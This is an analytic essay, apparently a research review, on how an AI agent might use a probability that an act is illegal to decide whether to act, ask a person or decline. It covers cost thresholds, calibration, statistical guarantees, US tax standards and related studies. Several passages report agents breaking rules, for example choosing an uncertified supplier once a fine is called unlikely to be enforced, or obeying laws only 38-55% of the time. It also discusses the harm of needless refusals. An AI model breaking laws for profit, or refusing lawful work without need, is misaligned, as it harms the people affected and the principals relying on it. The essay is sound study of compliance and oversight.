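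Lawyers with more than ten years of experience were no better calibrated than the rest. This may be partly because lawyers misremembered their goals and so could not learn much from the results. When the researchers later asked lawyers whether they had achieved their original goal, without repeating what it was, 66% said they had, nine percentage points more than actually had. Asking lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving an estimate did not reduce overconfidence.

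These figures are not a direct benchmark for language models. The lawyers chose their own goals, knew the evidence and could influence the result. About 59% of the cases settled, which means many forecasts were about what an opponent would accept rather than how a judge would rule.

### Predicting courts and obeying the law

Some would argue that a model should only forecast court rulings, because the probability of a ruling is the only legal probability anyone can properly test. Courts produce a steady supply of rulings, and nobody has to decide who counts as a reasonable interpreter. He et al., by contrast, admit that their choice of twelve interpretive strategies was subjective. The idea that law is a prediction of what courts will do goes back at least to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who defended it in 1897.

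A model's forecast of how a court will rule can be tested, and so can its estimate of how many people favour each reading, since surveys can measure that. Rulings exist only for disputes that somebody took to court and did not settle, so a model that is calibrated on those disputes may not be calibrated on questions about everyday conduct.

The main objection is that obeying the law means more than predicting enforcement. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who accept a legal rule treat it as a reason to act, not just as a sign that punishment is likely. A judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict their own ruling. The tenant may never sue over $400, so the chance that a court ever rules against her landlord could be 3%, but that does not make it 97% likely that he is legally entitled to keep the money.

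A forecast of what the court would decide if she sued avoids this problem, but not the problem of courts that depart from the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that researchers had previously run with professional judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for a party did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and prompting failed to make GPT-4o decide more like them. A later paper, *Judge AI* (2026), reports that GPT mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, while the judges did so in 61% of theirs. The judges avoided mentioning sympathy, so published opinions would give a model trained on them little evidence of its influence.

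Sympathy influenced neither GPT nor the judges in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), although other experiments have found this effect. GPT followed the law at least as often as the judges in every condition, and the judges followed a clear rule more often than a flexible standard. A model that applied the law perfectly would therefore mispredict some of the judges' decisions.

If sympathy influences judges, an accurate forecast has to account for it. The forecast probability that the landlord's conduct is illegal would then be lower if the tenant were unlikeable, and a landlord who relied on that number would treat her worse for a reason the law does not recognise. Forecasting the rulings of an ideal court that ignores sympathy and hears the best arguments from both sides would avoid this problem, but no such court issues rulings, so the forecast would be as hard to test as confidence in the best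 reading.

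## Using a legal probability to decide whether an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. It can act on a wrong legal answer itself, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it. Suppose the landlord in the earlier example uses an agent to manage his flats, and the agent is about to keep $400 of the tenant's deposit. It estimates a probability $p$ that keeping the money is illegal. Whether it should go ahead depends on $p$ and on how harmful it would be to keep the money illegally or to give up money the landlord could legally keep.

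### The threshold for acting

Let $L$ be the cost of committing a violation and $V$ the cost of needlessly declining a lawful act. Assume that carrying out a lawful act and declining an illegal one cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of $pL$, and declining has an expected cost of $(1-p)V$. The agent should act only when

$$pL < (1-p)V, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

With $V = 1$ and $L = 19$, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The reasoning is the same as for the answering threshold, except that the penalty is now real harm instead of lost points. $L$ should therefore include the harm to the tenant as well as the fine the landlord expects to pay.

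The agent can also ask a person. If asking adds a loss of 0.3 from time and delay, and the person always gives the right answer, acting has a lower expected loss than asking when $19p < 0.3$, or $p$ is below about 1.6%. Declining has a lower expected loss than asking when $1 - p < 0.3$, or $p$ is above 70%. Between those values, the agent should ask.

| Probability that the act is illegal | Cost of acting | Cost of declining | Cost of asking | Best choice |
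|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.30 | act |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | ask |
| 50% | 9.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | ask |
| 80% | 15.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | decline |

If asking cost more than 0.95, it would never be worthwhile, because either acting or declining would always be cheaper.

The 70% figure depends heavily on the reviewer being right. Suppose the reviewer approves one in twenty illegal acts by mistake but never rejects a lawful one. The expected loss from asking is then $0.3 + 0.05 \times 19p$. The threshold for acting hardly changes, but the agent should now decline above about 36%, because the reviewer will let through some of the illegal acts it refers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) proposes giving users more help at this point by explaining an action before the agent takes it, so that the user can correct or prevent a mistake.

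### Overconfidence near the threshold

Suppose an agent that cannot ask anyone carries out acts it rates just over 95% likely to be lawful, but only 80% of them are. The average loss per act is then 0.2 × 19, or 3.8, compared with 0.8 for declining. An agent that can ask would avoid this loss, because it would ask at 95%. But it would still act alone at 99%. If only 90% of the acts it rates at 99% are lawful, the average loss per act is 1.9, more than six times the loss from asking.

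*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a general result for an agent that can either act or pass the decision to a person. If the agent's probability estimates are all too high or all too low by the same amount, its expected loss rises with the size of the error. For example, an agent that overestimates the probability that an action is lawful by 15 percentage points, and acts only when its estimate is at least 95%, will act when the true probability is as low as 80%.

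Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss this fault almost entirely. Suppose an agent rates 1,000 acts and is perfectly calibrated on 950 of them. It rates the other 50 as 5% likely to be illegal, when 20% of them are. Its ECE is

$$\frac{50}{1000} \times |0.20 - 0.05| = 0.0075$$

That is about a seventh of Jev's 0.053 in the tests of decision models. But carrying out those 50 acts would produce ten violations and a total loss of 190, compared with a loss of 40 for declining them.

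Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they passed decisions to a person. The tasks included predicting whether a loan would be approved and whether readers would call a comment toxic. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but on individual groups of cases it ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on comments. An agent with that pattern would ask a person too often about some kinds of action and too rarely about others.

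The only way to know how an agent performs near its threshold is to test it there. Suppose lawyers check $n$ acts that the agent would carry out alone and find no violations. If the true violation rate were $r$, the chance of a clean result would be $(1-r)^n$. To support a ceiling of $r$ with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

This gives 59 cases for a 5% ceiling and 189 for the 1.6% ceiling. With one violation, the numbers rise to 93 and about 300. GPT-6 Sol made no errors on about 23 confident diagnoses in the rheumatology test, which supports a ceiling of only about 12%.

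The number of clean cases needed grows quickly as violations become more serious. If $L$ were 99 instead of 19, the agent could act alone only if its violation rate were below about 0.3%, and supporting that ceiling would take nearly 1,000 clean cases. The lawyers' labels would also have to be very reliable. If the lawyers disagreed as much as the graders did in the 2024 study of legal research tools, nobody could measure a violation rate of 1.6%.

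### Recalibration and statistical guarantees

Recalibration replaces the agent's probability that an act is illegal with the rate at which past acts given similar probabilities turned out to be illegal. If lawyers find that 20% of the acts rated near 5% were illegal, the system treats later ratings of 5% as 20% and refers those acts to a person. Platt scaling made the same kind of correction for the chatbots in the Stanford and Yale test.

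Recalibration does not make an agent better at telling legal acts from illegal ones, so a recalibrated agent may never act alone. Under the 1.6% rule, it never will if 4% of even the acts it rates safest are illegal. *Commit or Abstain?* shows that better calibration can add little. When Demir trained a small legal model partly on Jev's probabilities, its calibration error on the ordinary task fell from 0.043 to 0.022. When the right holding could be missing, the model abstained more often but was no more accurate.

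Labelled cases can also provide a guarantee. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with a list of candidate thresholds and a maximum acceptable error rate. For each threshold, the method counts the labelled answers it would accept and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. With no errors among $n$ accepted answers, the exact limit is

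$$1 - \gamma^{1/n}$$

where $\gamma$ is the allowed chance that the limit is too low. With $\gamma$ at 5%, this gives the 59 and 189 cases above. (A simpler formula in the same paper would need about 600 for the 5% ceiling.) The method picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the limit below the maximum. If none qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

Trying several thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the proof divides the allowed chance of error among them. With 20 thresholds, the required numbers of clean cases rise from 59 to 117 and from 189 to 377. The proof also requires choosing the thresholds before seeing the results. The printed algorithm omits both precautions, so a developer who copied it would not get the guarantee.

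Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, derive a lower limit on the share of answers that are right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \geq \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \times \frac{c}{n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of right answers among $n$ labelled cases, $1-\alpha$ is the share of questions the system aims to answer, and $1-\beta$ is the minimum share of its right answers that it keeps. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, answers half of the questions and keeps at least 75% of its right answers. With many labelled cases, at least 0.75/0.5 × 0.6, or 90%, of the answers it gives should be right. The formula treats the accuracy in the sample as the model's true accuracy, which is risky with few cases. Across six datasets, 75% of the answers the system gave were right on average. The 25% error rate is five times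 the limit for the agent without a reviewer.

A guarantee of at most 5% error covers only the average across accepted cases. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 acts, of which 800 each have a 0.5% chance of being illegal and 200 each have a 20% chance. The expected violation rate is 4.4%, which satisfies the guarantee, but the agent should have declined or asked about all 200 risky acts. A firm could reduce this problem by testing each type of act separately, but it would need another set of labelled cases for each type.

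*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a robot planner, KnowNo, that already uses a guarantee of this kind to decide when to act. A language model scores several possible next actions, and the planner keeps those above a threshold set using labelled examples. If one action remains, the robot takes it; otherwise it asks for help. However, KnowNo deals with uncertainty about what the user meant, not about what the law allows.

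### When future acts differ from past ones

All of these guarantees assume that the labelled cases and future ones are like random draws from the same pool. That is reasonable for a fixed set of exam questions but doubtful for law.

A change in the law can immediately make old labels wrong. If the legislature amended the deposit statute so that the landlord's list had to arrive within 30 days, every past case of a list mailed on day 29 and received on day 32 would need a new label. The agent's probabilities might stay the same, and the firm's certificate would still show a low error rate. The safest response is to stop the agent acting alone on any question the change affects until lawyers have labelled new cases, although collecting another 189 cases could take years for rare acts.

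It would help if agents became less confident when the law changed. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, most of the models often answered "unknown" when asked to confirm that one case had overruled another. But those models were given the relevant opinions, while an agent that has not found the new decision has no reason to become less confident.

Moving to another jurisdiction causes a similar problem. Testing each of the fifty American states separately would take 9,450 clean cases in total at the 1.6% ceiling. Several bodies of law can also apply to one act. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) lists federal statutes, Quebec's own privacy law, municipal by-laws and international treaties among the rules that may govern a single text in Quebec. It also notes that there may be no accepted benchmark for a given legal setting. A threshold is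 unlikely to transfer unchanged, since in the earlier tests of Jev, one that worked on one question set failed on another.

The departure from the assumption that is hardest to handle is that agents choose their own acts. A test set usually contains acts that someone else selected, but an agent may compare many ways of reaching a goal and pick the most profitable one that passes its legal check. Suppose the check wrongly passes 1% of illegal plans. If the agent considers 20 illegal plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Illegal plans that pass may also be the most profitable, because they avoid the cost of complying. A fair test would therefore use the acts the agent selects after its search, with the same tools and incentives it will have when deployed.

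A reviewer sees the acts the agent asks about, but the firm also gets no labels for the acts it carries out without asking unless it audits them. If the firm audits one in twenty at random, it will take about 3,800 of these acts to collect 190 labels.

### Proposals for agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known proposal for agents of this kind, argues that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. It accepts that what the law requires is often unclear, and it does not settle how likely an act must be to be unlawful before an agent should refuse. It suggests that agents should probably be allowed to sometimes take acts they predict may be unlawful, at least for some laws, because it can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular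 facts, society does not expect perfect compliance with every law, and legal systems may need some disobedience to develop.

They also discuss whose judgement the agent should follow. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could destabilise the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to be tested in court.

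This choice would change what the landlord's agent does. In the earlier example, the forecast probability that a court would rule against the landlord was 0.90, while confidence in the best reading put the probability of illegality at 0.30. With the losses used here, the agent should decline if it relies on the forecast, but ask a person if it relies on its own reading.

O'Keefe and colleagues would also limit what can go into the forecast. An agent should not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury or obtaining a pardon, because none of these bears on whether the act is legal. They compare this to how US federal courts predict the way a state's highest court would rule on an unsettled point of state law. A federal court could not properly base its prediction on the swing justice taking bribes.

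If every agent followed court forecasts, a single trial judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen federal trial judges hear disputes about the law governing such agents. Sudden changes would then depend less on one judge's views, but each would still make old test cases obsolete.

Later work has raised further considerations but has not proposed a probability threshold. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, treat predicting judgments as a crucial task for law-following agents. They expect agents to consult lawyers in some situations, but warn that doing so for every legal question would make them much less efficient. They also see a danger in letting an agent learn its own signs of illegality. If it learned that men commit more violent crimes, it might refuse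 a man's request but grant the same request from a woman, which could violate discrimination law.

Needless refusals can also be very harmful. In one of the workshop's examples, an autonomous weapon wrongly declines to engage a lawful target and so endangers allied soldiers. This makes $V$ very large in the formula, as well as $L$, so the threshold is not always low when a violation would do serious harm.

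### Confidence standards in US tax law

US tax rules already use confidence standards for people who act under legal uncertainty. A taxpayer who substantially understates income tax may owe a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. For an ordinary item, the taxpayer can avoid this penalty by having "substantial authority" for the position. A weaker "reasonable basis" is enough if the return discloses the position. The standard is stricter for preparers who advise on tax shelters, who must reasonably believe that the position would more likely than not succeed.

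The Treasury's regulations define "more likely than not" as a chance above 50%. They rank substantial authority below that standard and above a reasonable basis, but don't give it a percentage. Tax advisers commonly read substantial authority as about 40% and a reasonable basis as about 20%. The table converts each percentage into the ratio of $L$ to $V$ at which the cost rule would give the same threshold.

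| Standard | Chance that the position is right | Highest acceptable chance that it is wrong | Implied ratio of L to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis, with disclosure | about 20% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Substantial authority | about 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| More likely than not | above 50% | 50% | 1 |
| The agent in the example | above 95% | 5% | 19 |

The tax standards are, with good reason, far more permissive than the agent's 5%. They decide only whether the taxpayer pays a penalty; a taxpayer who turns out to be wrong owes the tax and interest either way. The government can usually correct the error years later by collecting what is owed. But a tenant who misses a rent payment because an agent kept her deposit may not be able to undo the consequences.

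Disclosing a doubtful tax position is somewhat like asking a person, since it lets the tax authority examine the position, and it lowers the confidence required to take it. An agent could likewise have more freedom to take reversible actions that it reports at once. Under the tax regulations, the chance of escaping an audit also doesn't count toward the strength of a position. An agent needs the same rule, or it could treat a violation that nobody is likely to notice as nearly lawful.

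Under the regulations, a position has substantial authority if the weight of the authorities supporting it is substantial compared with the weight of those against it. This is not quite a probability, and both sides of a question can meet the test. A calibrated forecast of the court's ruling would not by itself show that a taxpayer had substantial authority.

### A safety margin for factual error

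An agent can understand the law perfectly and still break it because it has the facts wrong. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured this with a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. The rules put the centre cell off limits unless the robot first took the cube to a checkpoint and a sign turned green. A separate program applied the rules, so their meaning was not in doubt, but the robot had to estimate the cube's position from images and predict where each push would leave it.

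An agent that discarded every push it predicted to be illegal followed the law in 64.7% of 400 runs. It complied in 93% when the simulator supplied the true positions, so errors about position accounted for most of the violations. These errors averaged 3.1 cm in cells about 13 cm wide, but one in a hundred was 19 cm or more. When the agent treated the cube as if it extended 4 cm further than it did, compliance rose to 88.7%. The robot also reached its goal more often, because an illegal entry could freeze it for the rest of the run.

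An equivalent margin for a legal probability would be to act only when the probability of a violation is below 1%, even if the costs alone would allow 5%. Like the 4 cm margin, it would absorb small errors but not rare large ones. It also would not settle how to read the rule. The same agent's measured compliance changed by up to 32 percentage points, more than the margin gained, depending on whether the ban applied to the cube's centre or its whole area, and whether it applied during a push or only between pushes.

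The team also changed the rules partway through each run, requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of those it had entered with permission, which the change withdrew. A fallback rule directing the robot to leave the cell got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. An agent that acts on a legal probability will need a similar fallback, because a lawful act can become unlawful before it is finished.

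### Violations that no benefit should justify

The cost rule permits any violation if a needless refusal would be harmful enough. With $L$ at 19 and $V$ at 1, the agent refuses once the probability that an act is illegal reaches 5%. If $V$ rises to 100, the threshold becomes 100/119, or 84%, and the agent would take an action it considers 80% likely to be illegal. Many people would object that an agent should not commit fraud or violence on those terms, however harmful a needless refusal would be.

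There is evidence that stating the fine for a violation can weaken compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models recommend a supplier for a company. A regulation required an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 cut its compliance to 34%, though five of the twelve models still complied every time.

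The robot study also tested an agent that penalized each predicted violation, with a penalty equal to half a cell of progress towards the goal. This agent reached the goal in 96% of runs but obeyed the rule about the centre cell in only about 45%. The agent that ruled violations out reached the goal in 66% of runs and obeyed that rule in about 66%.

One could reply to the objection that these agents used the wrong costs. The rule derived above excludes any gain from an illegal act, because $V$ is only the loss from declining a *lawful* act. An agent applying the rule properly would not count the $2,400 it could save by ignoring the regulation, and it would count the environmental harm as well as the fine. This reply resolves the supplier example, but not the case in which a correctly calculated $V$ is very large.

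A stronger reply is to treat some violations separately. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that it matters much more for an agent to avoid murder than jaywalking. A developer could list the most serious offences and set a fixed, very low threshold for each that no benefit can raise. *PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated characters that sometimes have good reason to break a rule, has a similar limit. If the legitimacy score for breaking the rule is too low, the character must comply whatever the benefit. The system weighs risks and benefits only when the score is above that level.

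An agent with fixed limits still needs a probability, because it has to judge whether an act falls under a prohibition. An agent that refused every act with any chance of being fraud could not send an invoice. But an agent that carries out 100,000 acts, each with a 0.1% chance of being a serious crime, should expect to commit 100 serious crimes, so the probability it accepts for each act has to reflect the number of acts as well as the harm each could do.

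### Whether agents act on their legal confidence

No published experiment appears to have measured a language model agent's confidence that an act is legal and tested whether that confidence determines if the agent acts, asks or declines. Existing studies each cover part of the question.

*Normative active inference* (2025) is the closest study in design, though it does not use a language model. It simulates a driving agent that is unsure whether ordinary or emergency traffic rules apply. In ordinary traffic, the agent may cross a dashed line, and a siren suggests an emergency. In one condition, the agent crosses a solid line soon after hearing the siren. Its beliefs about the legal context affect its moves, but the researchers built that connection into the model.

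Tests of language model agents have measured whether the agents obey the law, but not how confident they are that an action is legal. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models ordinary office tasks that they could carry out legally or illegally under European Union law. The researchers discarded any run in which a model did not use the necessary tool, so an agent that stopped to ask a person would have earned no credit. In the remaining runs, the models acted lawfully 38% to 55% of the time. Adding the relevant legal text to the prompt made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested that way.

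*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had agents choose images for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Each image file stated whether the image was copyrighted or in the public domain, and the test excluded cases with a plausible fair use defence. An agent that read the file therefore had little reason to be unsure. Fair use cases would better test a probability threshold, because lawyers often disagree about fair use.

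Research outside law gives good reason to doubt that a model's confidence determines what it does. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve frontier models questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a share price would rise. The models could make a prediction, search the web or decline. They predicted 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market data, but their stated probabilities barely changed. In a related experiment, a panel of invented data had about the same effect as a real one. A legal memo full of irrelevant citations might likewise make an agent act without making it more confident.

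Four of the twelve models did not show this effect and never made a prediction when they saw a panel. Asking models to classify each question before acting may be a simple remedy. When Aggarwal did this, the models classified the question as unknowable 90% of the time and then made a prediction in only 0.4% of those cases. A developer could similarly require an agent to record whether a legal question is settled before it chooses what to do.

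Training can also teach a model to apply the cost rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to read a stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. It chose correctly in almost every test, including on a type of task not used in training. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up figures and its score fell to about 84%. For a legal agent, the missing figure would be the probability that the act is illegal.
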